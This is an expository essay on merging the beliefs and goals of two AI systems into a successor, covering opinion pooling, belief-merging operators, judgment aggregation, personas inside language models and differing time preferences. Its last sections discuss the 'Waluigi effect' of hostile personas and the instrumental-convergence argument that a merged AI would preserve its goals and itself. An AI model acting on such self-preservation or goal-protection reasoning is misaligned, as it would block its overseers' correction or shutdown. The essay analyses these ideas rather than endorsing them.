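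Whether 91% is a sensible answer depends on why the second AI is at 50%. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for parties that have the same information but interpret it differently. If instead both AIs started at 50% and only the first has seen any evidence, the merged system should be at 99%, because the first AI's evidence is all there is. For cases like this, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them, then scaling the results to add up to one, which gives 99% here. If each AI had reached 90% from separate evidence, multiplying would give almost 99%, while both pools would stay at 90% and waste half the evidence.

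### Treating every event separately

In a linear pool, the merged probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the parties give to that event. Statisticians call this eventwise independence. The parties can therefore merge their beliefs one question at a time, and adding a new question never changes the answer to an old one.

The logarithmic pool lacks this property. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) shows this with two weather forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a chance of one sixth and light rain one third, and the other reverses these numbers. If they pool their opinions on rain and no rain, the chance of no rain stays at 50%. If they pool their opinions on heavy rain, light rain and no rain, it rises to about 51.5%. The geometric average of two unequal numbers is lower than their ordinary average, so probability shifts from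 the outcomes on which the forecasters disagree to the one on which they agree. Two AIs that used this pool would first have to agree on how finely to divide the possibilities.

Dietrich and List cite a theorem from the early 1980s about eventwise independence, which requires a rule to treat every event separately. If there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule also keeps any set of probabilities that all the parties share, it must be a linear pool, with the same weights for every event. A merged system that uses such a rule therefore can't rely on one parent for chemistry and the other for engineering. Suppose an asteroid consists mainly of iron, nickel or rock. One AI gives these 60%, 20% and 20%, and the other gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. A successor that followed the first AI on iron and the second on rock would give those two outcomes a total probability of 120%.

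Averaging can also create connections that neither parent believes exist. Suppose two AIs agree that whether a rocket launch succeeds is unrelated to whether a distant asteroid contains iron. One gives each event a probability of 80%, so it gives both together 64%. The other gives each 20%, and both together 4%. Their linear pool gives each event 50% and both together 34%, but if the events were unrelated, the probability of both would be only 25%. If the launch succeeds, the merged system therefore raises its probability that the asteroid contains iron from 50% to 68%.

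A successful launch suggests that the more optimistic AI is the better forecaster, which might be a reason to trust it about the asteroid's iron too. Still, neither parent would accept the launch as evidence about the asteroid. The logarithmic pool keeps the two events unrelated here, but Elkin and Pettigrew point out that it doesn't always do so.

### Evidence before or after the merger

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If both parties receive the same evidence, the merged beliefs are the same whether the parties update before pooling or the merged system updates afterwards.

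The linear pool does not meet this requirement. In the asteroid example, a positive result from a test that is right nine times in ten takes the paperclip AI from 80% to 97.3% sure that there is iron, and the staple AI from 30% to 79.4%. If they pool their beliefs after seeing the result, the average is 88.4%. If they merge first, their successor starts at 55%, and the same result takes it to 91.7%. Anyone who controls when the evidence arrives can therefore choose between the two answers.

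With the logarithmic pool, the answer is 92.2% in both cases. The reason is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For a question with two answers, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric average of the AIs' odds. A positive result multiplies each AI's odds by nine, so it also multiplies their geometric average by nine. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under some technical conditions, no other rule of this kind has this property.

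Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a merged belief needs to satisfy external Bayesianity. In their example, Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks Sugar probably lost. They are equally expert, so at first their opinions about today's race should count equally. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems natural to give his opinion more weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

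The linear pool makes exactly this adjustment if the averaging happens before the evidence arrives. By a theorem of Raiffa's, a successor that averages its parents' beliefs once and then updates normally acts as if it were raising the weight of whichever parent gave the evidence a higher probability. The paperclip AI gave the positive test result a probability of 74% and the staple AI gave it 34%, so the weight on the paperclip AI's beliefs rises from 50% to 68.5%. Averaging 97.3% and 79.4% with the new weights gives 91.7%, the same answer as before. Critch and Russell's formula multiplies the parties' weights by the same two probabilities, but its weights also determine whose goal the system pursues. If a successor merges beliefs and goals separately, the parent that predicts badly loses influence over the beliefs but not over the goal.

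### Why no rule has both properties

With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can treat every event separately and also give the same answer whether evidence arrives before or after merging, unless it copies one party and ignores the rest. Elkin and Pettigrew derive this from the results above. A rule that treats events separately and respects unanimous opinions must be a linear pool, and the timing of evidence can change a linear pool's answer unless one party has all the weight. With only two outcomes, these requirements don't conflict, because an AI's probability for one outcome fixes its probability for the other.

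Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the early work on such rules in *Combining Probability Distributions*. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), they thought critics made too much of these inconsistencies, because a pooled distribution is not any one individual's belief and there is no reason for it to behave like one. That is a fair defence of a report summarising what a panel of experts thinks, but not of a merged AI, which is a single agent and has to act on the pooled probabilities.

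Dietrich and List think the choice of pooling method depends on its purpose. They think a linear pool can be a fair procedure for representing what the parties believe, but they see no good case for using it to find the truth. Two AIs that both want their successor to have accurate beliefs would do better to share all their evidence and then use the logarithmic pool for any remaining disagreement.

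### Merging statements

Some systems store beliefs as statements without probabilities, as a database or a set of rules does. If two such systems contradict each other, putting all their statements together gives an inconsistent set, from which standard logic allows any conclusion at all. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review the standard solution, which they had set out in full by 2002. A merging operator takes each party's beliefs and an integrity constraint, which is a statement that the result must satisfy, such as a law of nature or a budget limit. The operator has to meet nine postulates, which come to the following in plain words:

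- The result satisfies the constraint, and it is consistent as long as the constraint is.
- If the parties' beliefs are compatible with each other and with the constraint, the result is simply all of them together.
- Only the meaning of the statements matters, not their wording.
- When two parties merge, the result can't be compatible with one party's beliefs and incompatible with the other's.
- If two groups merge separately and their results are compatible, merging everyone gives exactly the two results combined.
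- If a stricter constraint still allows some of the situations that the merged belief left open, the new merged belief leaves open exactly those.

The last of these closely resembles Nash's contraction independence, with situations in place of bargains.

The usual way to build such an operator is to measure distances:

1. List every situation that the constraint allows, where a situation says of each basic statement whether it is true or false.
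2. For each situation and each party, count how many basic statements would have to change to reach the nearest situation that fits the party's beliefs.
3. Combine the parties' distances into one score for each situation, for instance by adding them up.
4. Keep the situations with the lowest score. The merged system believes whatever is true in all of them.

### A compromise that both sides reject

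Let p be "the asteroid contains iron", q "it contains nickel" and r "a spacecraft can reach it". One system believes all three. The other believes r but thinks p and q are both false. Without a constraint, there are eight possible situations. The table shows the four in which r is true.

| Situation (r is true) | Distance from the first system | Distance from the second system | Sum | Larger distance |
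|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and nickel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Iron only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nickel only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the four situations where r is false, the sum is always 4 and the larger distance is at least 2, so these situations are never among the best. Minimising the sum leaves all four situations in the table, so the merged system believes that a spacecraft can reach the asteroid and has no opinion about iron or nickel.

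Minimising the larger distance leaves only the two middle rows, so the merged system believes that the asteroid contains exactly one of the two metals. Both parents would reject this, because the first thinks the asteroid has both metals and the second thinks it has neither. The result still satisfies the fairness postulate, since it is equally incompatible with both parents' beliefs.

A rule that looks only at the largest distance fails a different postulate, the one about merging two groups. Konieczny and Pino Pérez therefore prefer a refinement that breaks ties by comparing the next-largest distances. The refinement meets all nine postulates and still gives "exactly one" here.

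Adding the constraint "p if and only if q" repairs the result. It removes the two middle rows, and the remaining two tie under both methods. The merged system then believes that the asteroid is within reach and has either both metals or neither. Both parents already believed the part about the metals, but minimising the sum had lost that belief and minimising the larger distance had contradicted it. This happened because both methods count changes to basic statements, and "p if and only if q" wasn't one of them.

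The outcome therefore depends on which statements count as basic. Suppose the systems describe the asteroid with "it contains iron" and "it contains both metals or neither". They now disagree about only one basic statement instead of two, and both methods give "both or neither" without any constraint. The postulate about wording does not prevent this, because it applies only once the parties share a list of basic statements. Two AIs that developed separately would have to agree on that list, and their choice could change what the successor believes.

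Other operators rule out the unwanted compromise directly. *Disjunctive Merging* describes methods that keep only situations that at least one party considers possible. One of them compares the smallest distances first and, when there is no constraint, gives "both or neither" in this example. *On Consensus in Belief Merging* (2018) requires the result to be compatible with the beliefs of every party whose beliefs fit the constraint. This excludes "exactly one" but allows a result that expresses no opinion about the metals.

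### Merging goals in the same way

The same operators can merge goals if each party writes its goal as a statement about how things should be. In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, four co-owners of a block of flats consider building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is that building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind paying more rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park, also without a rent increase.

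Minimising the sum of the distances means building everything and raising the rent. This gives the first two owners everything they asked for but disappoints the third on all four points. Minimising the largest distance, with the refinement for ties, means building either the tennis court or the car park without raising the rent. No owner asked for just one of the two, but either result is at most two changes away from what each owner wanted.

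Adding up distances favours views held by more parties, so a party that could enter the merger as several copies of itself would gain from doing so. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call merging methods with this property majority operators. They call methods that favour middle-ground outcomes arbitration operators, and the refined method is one of these.

A compromise can serve both AIs badly when the parts of a goal are only useful together. Suppose one AI wants a mine and a railway to serve it, and the other wants the land left alone. If distance is the number of statements changed from each AI's original goals, minimising the larger distance builds either the mine or the railway, but not both. If a mine or railway alone is useless to the first AI, and any building at all spoils the land for the second, both would prefer a coin toss between their original goals, so the result isn't Pareto-optimal.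 The method fails because a count of changed statements is a poor substitute for a utility function. The constraint "build both or neither" would prevent this, but someone has to think of it before the merger.

### The discursive dilemma

Merging by distance takes a lot of work, since ten basic statements already allow 1,024 situations. A simpler method is to vote on each statement. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, explain why this can fail even when every voter is consistent. They start with a case from legal scholarship in which three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

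| Question before the court | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a valid contract? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant breach it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the law, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority also rejects liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' votes on every statement risks contradicting itself, and to stay consistent it must sometimes overrule a majority. In another of their examples, three employees all vote against giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, even though majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Together, those three judgments are supposed to be enough to justify funding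 the device.

If a statement passes only by majority, the dilemma can arise only with three or more voters. Two voters form a majority only when they agree, so the group accepts only what both already believe. If each voter's beliefs are consistent, the group's will be too, but the group will leave open everything the two disagree about.

A successor with two parents can still end up with contradictory beliefs if it uses a default to settle their disagreements. Suppose it believes any warning that either parent gives. One parent thinks the main valve is faulty and the backup works, and the other thinks the reverse. The successor concludes that both valves are faulty, but it also accepts that at least one works, because its parents agree on that.

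List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. No rule can handle every combination of consistent judgments, treat all members alike and all statements alike, and always give a complete and consistent result. Their theorem also covers groups of two. If two parties disagree about a statement, the statement and its denial have one supporter each, so a rule that treats members and statements alike must accept both or neither.

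In later work, Dietrich and List found that under similar conditions, which require a rule to treat each question separately and respect unanimous opinions, any linear pool can merge probabilities, but only a dictatorship can merge yes-or-no judgments. The court case shows why. If each yes counts as 100% and each no as 0%, the judges' average is 67% for a contract, 67% for a breach and 33% for both together. These probabilities are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when someone rounds them to yes or no.

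A group that needs yes-or-no answers can avoid contradiction by not deciding each statement separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes several ways to do this. The court could vote on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict from the results. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. It could also use a merging operator, which selects, from the positions the law allows, those with the smallest total distance from the judges' positions. The total is 4 for each judge's own position and 5 for the only other possibility, that there was neither a contract nor a breach. The three judges' positions tie, so the merged belief is consistent but doesn't settle whether the defendant is liable, and the court needs another rule to reach a verdict.

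## When does each party gain, by its own standard, from joining?

The logarithmic pool can combine goals as well as beliefs if an agent's probabilities also express what it wants. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) build a theory of merged agents on this idea in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, so an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to petting a cat. When agents combine, the merged system's probabilities are the logarithmic pool of the individual agents' probabilities.

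An agent's welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. For example, its welfare is −0.11 if it gave the outcome a 90% probability and −4.61 if it gave it 1%. An agent gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher when outcomes follow the merged system's probabilities than when they follow its own.

### Why the theory suits language models

A language model gives every possible next word a score. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Averaging two models' scores and then converting them to probabilities therefore gives the logarithmic pool of the models' probabilities. Unlike averaging network weights, this combines only the models' outputs, so it works even if the networks have different layouts, as long as the models share a vocabulary.

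Developers train language models to give a high log-probability to the word that comes next in a text. Lee and colleagues therefore treat log-probability as the model's utility. The merged system's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Some methods for combining models already work this way. *PoEM* (2026) blends several tuned versions of a model by adding up how much each version raised or lowered the log-probability of each next word. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that tuning a model for reward while penalising it for straying from several older models gives the same result as penalising it for straying from their logarithmic pool.

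*PoEM* treats pooling word by word as an approximation to pooling whole texts, and the two generally give different results. Suppose two models are each equally likely to begin an answer with "yes" or "no". They agree on what follows "yes", but "no" has two possible continuations, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%. Pooling word by word leaves the chance of "yes" at 50%. Pooling whole answers raises it to 62.5%, for the same reason that the weather forecasters' pool changed when they split rain into heavy and light. Lee and colleagues analyse one step at a time, so two models that both gain on the next word may not both gain on the whole answer.

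### Two outcomes and three

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes. One AI gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6. Their equally weighted pool gives it about 0.79. Both AIs favour this outcome, so each gains only if the merged system makes it more likely than that AI did. The second AI gains about 0.08, and the first loses 0.25.

If the second AI had given the outcome a probability of 0.3 instead, the two AIs would have different favourites. The pool would give that outcome about 0.66, so each AI's favourite would be less likely under the pool than under that AI alone, and both would lose. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the pool's probability always lies between those of the two AIs. Lee and colleagues proved that with two outcomes, two agents that disagree can never merge in a way that benefits one without harming the other.

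With three outcomes, both can gain. In the table, two AIs with equal weights share a favourite, A, but disagree about B and C.

| Probabilities | A | B | C | Change in each AI's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Second AI | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | +0.04 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The geometric average of 0.09 and 0.01 is only 0.03, so B and C both lose probability to A. Each AI dislikes the extra weight on the outcome it gave only 1%, but it gains slightly more from the higher probability of A and the lower probability of its other unlikely outcome.

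The linear pool leaves A at 0.90, and both AIs lose. Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never benefit one party without harming another, however many outcomes there are. A party's expected welfare falls when the merged probabilities are more uncertain or further from its own. An ordinary average of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so both effects lower the parties' average welfare. The linear pool also works like a lottery that puts one party in charge, and a party can do badly when the winner's preferences are very different from its own.

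### Gains come from shared favourites

Lee and colleagues show that any number of parties can all gain from joining. In their construction, every party is nearly certain of the same default outcome and gives a small probability to its own private alternative. Pooling almost eliminates the private alternatives and makes the default even more likely. This works for any weights, as long as no party has all the weight and the private alternatives are unlikely enough.

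Other parties are incompatible whatever their weights. Suppose one AI gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Each AI is indifferent between the two outcomes it doesn't favour, so it gains only if the merged system gives its favourite more than 0.90. Two outcomes can't both have a probability above 0.90, so the AIs can't both gain. Lee and colleagues prove that incompatible groups of any size exist, using parties that are each almost certain of a different outcome.

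By this standard, a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each put nearly all their probability on their own product would have no reason to merge. Yet both may prefer settling their conflict by coin toss to fighting a war. The theories give different answers because Lee and colleagues compare the merger with a world in which outcomes follow the agent's own probabilities, while a bargaining theorist compares it with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. Two AIs competing for the same steel can't both have the world follow their own probabilities, so the disagreement point is more relevant for them.

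An agent can gain by this measure without a partner. If the first AI in the table squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, the probability of A rises to 99% and the AI's expected welfare rises by 0.23, almost six times its gain from the merger. Lee and colleagues use the same effect in a proof where an agent gains by merging with a more extreme version of itself. The merger in the table helps each AI by making A more likely, which either could have done alone by concentrating more of its own probability on A.

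### Gains for a party and losses for its parts

A party can gain from joining even if part of it loses. Suppose the first AI in the table is an equally weighted logarithmic pool of two parts. One part gives A, B and C probabilities of about 91%, 9% and 0.1%, and the other gives them about 83%, 8% and 9%. Counting the parts separately doesn't change the merged system, because their pool is the first AI's original distribution. The first part loses about 0.07 from the merger, mainly because C now has a 3% chance instead of 0.1%, while the second gains about 0.25.

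Lee and colleagues proved that when every party in a group gains, any one of them can be divided so that one of its parts loses. For example, a merger between governments could benefit each government as a whole but still harm some of the interests they represent.

If every party gains from joining, they all still gain after a small enough change in their probabilities, because welfare varies smoothly with those probabilities. Lee and colleagues also prove that if a merged system can be divided into members who all gain, so can any system whose probabilities are close enough to its own.

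Nearly identical agents usually can't all gain, because to a first approximation one agent's gain is another's loss. Exceptions occur when their differences are exactly balanced. For example, agents with probabilities of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.90, 0.04, 0.06) both gain, though only by about 0.001.

### Is a prediction a desire?

The theory assumes that what an agent predicts is what it wants. But a language model that predicts a murder in the next chapter of a crime novel doesn't necessarily want one, and people can also expect things they don't want. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one mental state can't be both an expectation and a desire at once. A person reaching for a mug has to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. Some people with drug addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding yet still feel strongly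 compelled to take it.

Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. But active inference models often separate beliefs from preferences. *Active Inference* (2026) places beliefs in an agent's probabilities for the hidden state of the world, and desires in a separate distribution over what it would like to observe. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) write in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify that second distribution. Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that separating belief from desire is unnecessary, but he explains desire through several levels of inference, which is more complicated than a single list of probabilities for outcomes.

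Lee and colleagues justify their choice of utility as "dictated by the training objective", since training maximises log-probability. But training changes the model to fit a fixed text, so it rewards the model for predicting accurately, not for making the world more predictable. Their welfare measure instead keeps the agent's probabilities fixed and scores outcomes by how well they fit those probabilities.

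Tuning a model with rewards brings its probabilities closer to preferences, but they still depend on how likely each text was before tuning. *EXACT* (2026) derives the standard formula, in which the ideal tuned model multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results. Suppose a model originally gives one reply 20% of the time and another 0.2% of the time, and the reward factor is 20 times as large for the second. The tuned model still gives the first reply five times as often, so log-probability ranks it higher even though the second earned more reward.

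The agents in the theory may also not correspond to anything inside a real network. Lee and colleagues prove that any set of positive probabilities can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, so the agents that compose a model can't be identified from its outputs alone. They call their analysis of a model's personas a theoretical baseline and say the personas need not match any identifiable mechanism in a trained model.

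That analysis concerns the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to draw out. Lee and colleagues argue that if a developer strengthens a friendly persona but keeps overall behaviour almost unchanged, a hostile persona must grow to compensate. The simplest version of their theorem assumes that there is one hostile persona and that no other persona loses weight. These assumptions can't hold if the hostile persona grows, because the weights must add up to one, so some other persona has to lose weight if the friendly and hostile ones both gain it. That loss may be enough to keep behaviour unchanged without the hostile persona growing.

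### Coalitions with a reason to stay

Ngo had earlier proposed *coalitional agency*, a less formal account of how parts form a larger agent. It treats an agent's goals as smaller agents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests. These smaller agents bargain with each other and with a higher-level aim of making the agent's goals more systematic. Outside pressures affect their bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements. Ngo's examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the advantages of central power.

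On this view, a merged system should give its members a reason to keep to the agreement, rather than just assign them weights and add up their utilities. One familiar procedure that does this has one party cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The cutter protects itself by making two pieces it values equally, and neither party has to reveal its utility function. The parties can also use the procedure for cakes they didn't foresee when they made the agreement.

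Such a procedure can be wasteful. If the paperclip AI divides Alexander's two regions without knowing what the thumbtack AI wants, its safe choice is to put half of each region in each share. This loses the gain from using each region for the product it suits, which a system that weighted both goals equally would keep. If the parties can foresee their options and trust each other's reports, the weighted sum is better for both. Ngo's case for coalitions is strongest when the parties lack that foresight or trust.

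It is also unclear what would make bargains between an agent's parts binding. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now, so many agents might settle on keeping promises. But he admits an agent might still face strong pressure to abandon a costly promise it made when it knew less.

The original AIs no longer exist once a joint successor replaces them, so only parts of the new system could insist on the bargain. Those parts would need to understand their situation well enough to defend their interests. Ngo finds this plausible for parts that represent broad worldviews and less plausible for smaller parts. He describes the whole account as speculative and vague.

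## Do the merged goals stay the same over time?

Two AIs can agree on all the facts and on their starting weights and still build a successor whose priorities change as it runs. This happens when one is more patient than the other. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies utility for each step of delay. To an agent with a discount factor of 0.90, a unit of utility one step away is worth 0.90 now, and a unit two steps away is worth 0.81.

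Suppose the paperclip AI has a discount factor of 0.90 and the staple AI has one of 0.99. Their successor starts with equal weights and maximises the sum of their discounted utilities, as calculated on the day of the merger. At step 50, a unit of utility for the paperclip AI adds 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to that sum, while a unit for the staple AI adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The staple AI then has about 117 times the paperclip AI's weight. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, so the staple AI has 52% of the total weight after one step, 72% after ten and 99% after 50. In Critch and Russell's theorem, the weights depend on whose predictions come true, but here both AIs can calculate every future weight before they merge.

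The paperclip AI may still want the deal. Suppose the successor receives a tonne of steel at every step, and each parent's utility is the number of tonnes that go to its product. An even split forever is worth 5 to the paperclip AI and 50 to the staple AI. Making only paperclips for seven steps and only staples after that is worth 5.2 to the paperclip AI and 93 to the staple AI. A successor will follow this plan if the paperclip AI's starting weight is about 1.85 times the staple AI's. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) note in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* that parties with different patience can both gain by trading payoffs across time.

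### Equal at the start or equal at every step

The parents might prefer a successor that goes back to equal weights at every step, so that neither loses influence. But such a successor would make plans and later abandon them. Suppose it can have a benefit worth 10 to each parent now, or one worth 10.5 to each a step later. With equal weights, the immediate benefit scores 20 and the later one scores 10.5 × (0.90 + 0.99) = 19.8, so it takes the 10. If it plans now for the same choice at step 50, the more patient staple AI accounts for nearly all of the total. The earlier benefit scores 6.10 and the later one 6.34, so it plans to wait. But at step 50 it resets its weights, the scores are again 20 and 19.8, and it takes the 10.

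*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such reversals are costly. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they update it, each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

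| When they update the hotel | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

A system that maximises the total will plan to update the hotel after two years. If it resets to equal weights each year, it will decide each year to wait two more years, and will never update the hotel. Bob gets his favourite outcome, and the total is lower than planned.

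To carry out the two-year plan, the system must know how long it has been running, because the hotel looks the same every year until the update. A system that can't count could update with a one-in-four chance each year, but its expected total would be only 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues proved that there is always a plan that achieves the highest possible total using only the current situation and the number of steps so far. After enough steps, that plan follows the most patient principal's wishes and uses the others' only to break ties.

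### What the theorems rule out

The conflict arises even when the group doesn't add up its members' utilities. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the economists Jackson and Yariv considered parties who share a single stream of benefits and each discount the future at a constant rate. They required the group's utility function to be smooth, to respect unanimous preferences, and to be time-consistent, which they defined by two conditions. Adding the same benefit to the start of two streams, which delays both by a step, must not change which is better. The ranking also must not depend on periods in which the two streams are identical. They proved that the group must then use one member's discount factor. If all the members have different discount factors, the group must copy that member's preferences completely.

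Averaging the parties' discount factors, a natural compromise, violates unanimity. Suppose one party has a discount factor of 0, so it cares only about the first period, and the other has a discount factor of 1, so it cares only about the total. One stream pays 10, 10 and 10 over three periods, and another pays 11, 4 and 16. Both parties prefer the second stream, which pays more in the first period (11 against 10) and more in total (31 against 30). But a group with the average discount factor of 0.5 values the first stream at 17.5 and the second at 17, so it chooses the first. Jackson and Yariv compare this with Mongin's result that a group can't average its members' beliefs without breaking the Pareto principle. In this comparison, periods correspond to possible states of the world, and discount factors correspond to probabilities.

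Billot and Qu (2025) found in *Stationary altruism and time consistency* that a group can use an averaged discount factor if it has to respect unanimous preferences only in comparisons that involve two periods. If it must also respect them in comparisons that involve more periods, a group that isn't a dictatorship becomes more patient about choices further in the future, which leads to the same reversals as before.

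In *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), the economists Millner and Heal replied that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements. The first is that delaying two streams equally doesn't change their ranking. The second, time invariance, is that the group ranks future streams in the same way whatever the date. Neither is the same as sticking to a plan. A group that gives up time invariance can stick to its plans and still count every member, provided that it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor at every step. The 50-step example uses this rule. The 2015 theorem therefore still allows two AIs to build a successor that keeps to its plan, but not one that also judges each new day by the same standard as the first.

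Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, reached a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis assumed that:

- the parties and the merged system all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, use the same probabilities and stick to their plans;
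- the merged system is indifferent whenever every party is;
- the method works for any combination of preferences, and every party's preferences can affect the result.

He proved that a merged system can meet all these conditions only if its preferences depend on its history as well as its current situation. In practice, the system needs to store one extra number per party, the party's current weight, and multiply it by that party's discount factor at each step. A system trained on a fixed weighted sum of two reward functions, with one discount factor for both, therefore can't reproduce the bargain between a patient and an impatient party.

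Sprumont (2025), in *Two time-consistent Paretian solutions to the intertemporal resource allocation problem*, lets each party have its own stream of benefits. A group's rankings at different dates are consistent only if they all come from one ranking of entire histories, from the first step onwards. Sprumont derives two such rankings, one based on relative utilitarianism and one on Nash's rule, so the parties must again choose between bargaining rules, this time for whole histories.

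### Should the first plan bind forever?

Pitis doubts that a system should follow its first plan indefinitely, because the initial preferences would then determine everything it does later. His concern is partly with systems that serve several generations. He suggests two compromises: the system could reset its weights after a set number of steps, or it could mix a little of the original weights back in at each step, which he calls historical discounting.

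If the successor in the 50-step example mixes in 2% of the original weights at each step and uses the staple AI's discount factor as its own, the paperclip AI's share of the weight is about 16% after 50 steps instead of 1%, and never falls much lower. The drawback is that the system departs slightly from its earlier plans. Pitis's argument is stronger for a system commissioned by two governments, whose citizens change, than for a successor to two AIs that no longer exist. Those AIs knew how the weights would change when they chose the plan, and they have no later generations with a claim on the system.

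### Reopening the deal

In the steel example, the paperclip AI has received everything it was due by the end of the seventh step. The rest of the plan is worth nothing to it, while a new deal with an even split would be worth 5. It therefore has a reason to renegotiate, even though it hasn't learned anything new or changed its mind.

The original deal fails if the paperclip AI can reopen it later. Suppose the paperclip AI can withdraw after seven steps and take half the steel from then on. The plan is then worth only about 47 to the staple AI, less than the 50 it would get from an even split at the outset, so it rejects the deal. A less extreme schedule doesn't help. If the paperclip AI can claim an even split at any time, the rest of the plan must always be worth at least 5 to it. An even split meets that requirement while leaving the most for the staple AI, so neither gains from their difference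 in patience. Lehrer and Pauzner found more generally that many trades across time can't be sustained when each player is free to act in its own interest, however patient the players are.

A joint successor avoids this problem if its parents cease to exist, because neither is left to withdraw. Both AIs can then gain from trading early steel for late steel. This gives AIs with different discount factors a reason to prefer a full merger to an alliance.

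The goals of a commissioned system are less secure, because its principals are still around after the signing and may keep the power to shut it down or order changes. Millner and Heal describe how reopening a deal could look to the more patient side. Twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who ignores the past will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her money. In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima (2023) shows that the problem can arise even if everyone has the same preferences, including the same patience. A rule that reduces inequality regardless of the past still conflicts with the Pareto principle and time consistency.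 Miyagishima instead proposes holding people responsible for their past choices.

But the people who reopen a deal may not be the ones who benefited from it. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds an oil deposit that will last for generations, and the citizens living in each period decide how much to extract. Millner and Heal think it more realistic to expect a fresh decision each time, because past and future citizens have no vote. Two governments that share an AI are in a similar position. The officials at step 50 did not receive the early benefits their predecessors bargained for, and they may see only a system that gives their country 1% of the weight.

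### Would the merged system keep its own compromise?

Even if no outsider can reopen the deal, the merged system might be able to rewrite its own goal. The usual argument that it wouldn't is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats this argument, listing goal preservation with self-preservation and acquiring resources as aims that would help with almost any goal. A successor that values paperclips and staples in a ratio of 3 to 2 would expect a worse outcome, by its current values, if it changed the ratio to 1 to 1. It would therefore protect the compromise, including the part that serves the weaker parent.

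Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, being rational about means only requires an agent to pursue the goals it has at the time. An agent that gives up a goal and later fails to achieve it hasn't failed at anything it still wants, so it doesn't act irrationally at any point. They conclude that this kind of rationality doesn't rule out AIs abandoning their goals, but they don't predict that AIs will do so.

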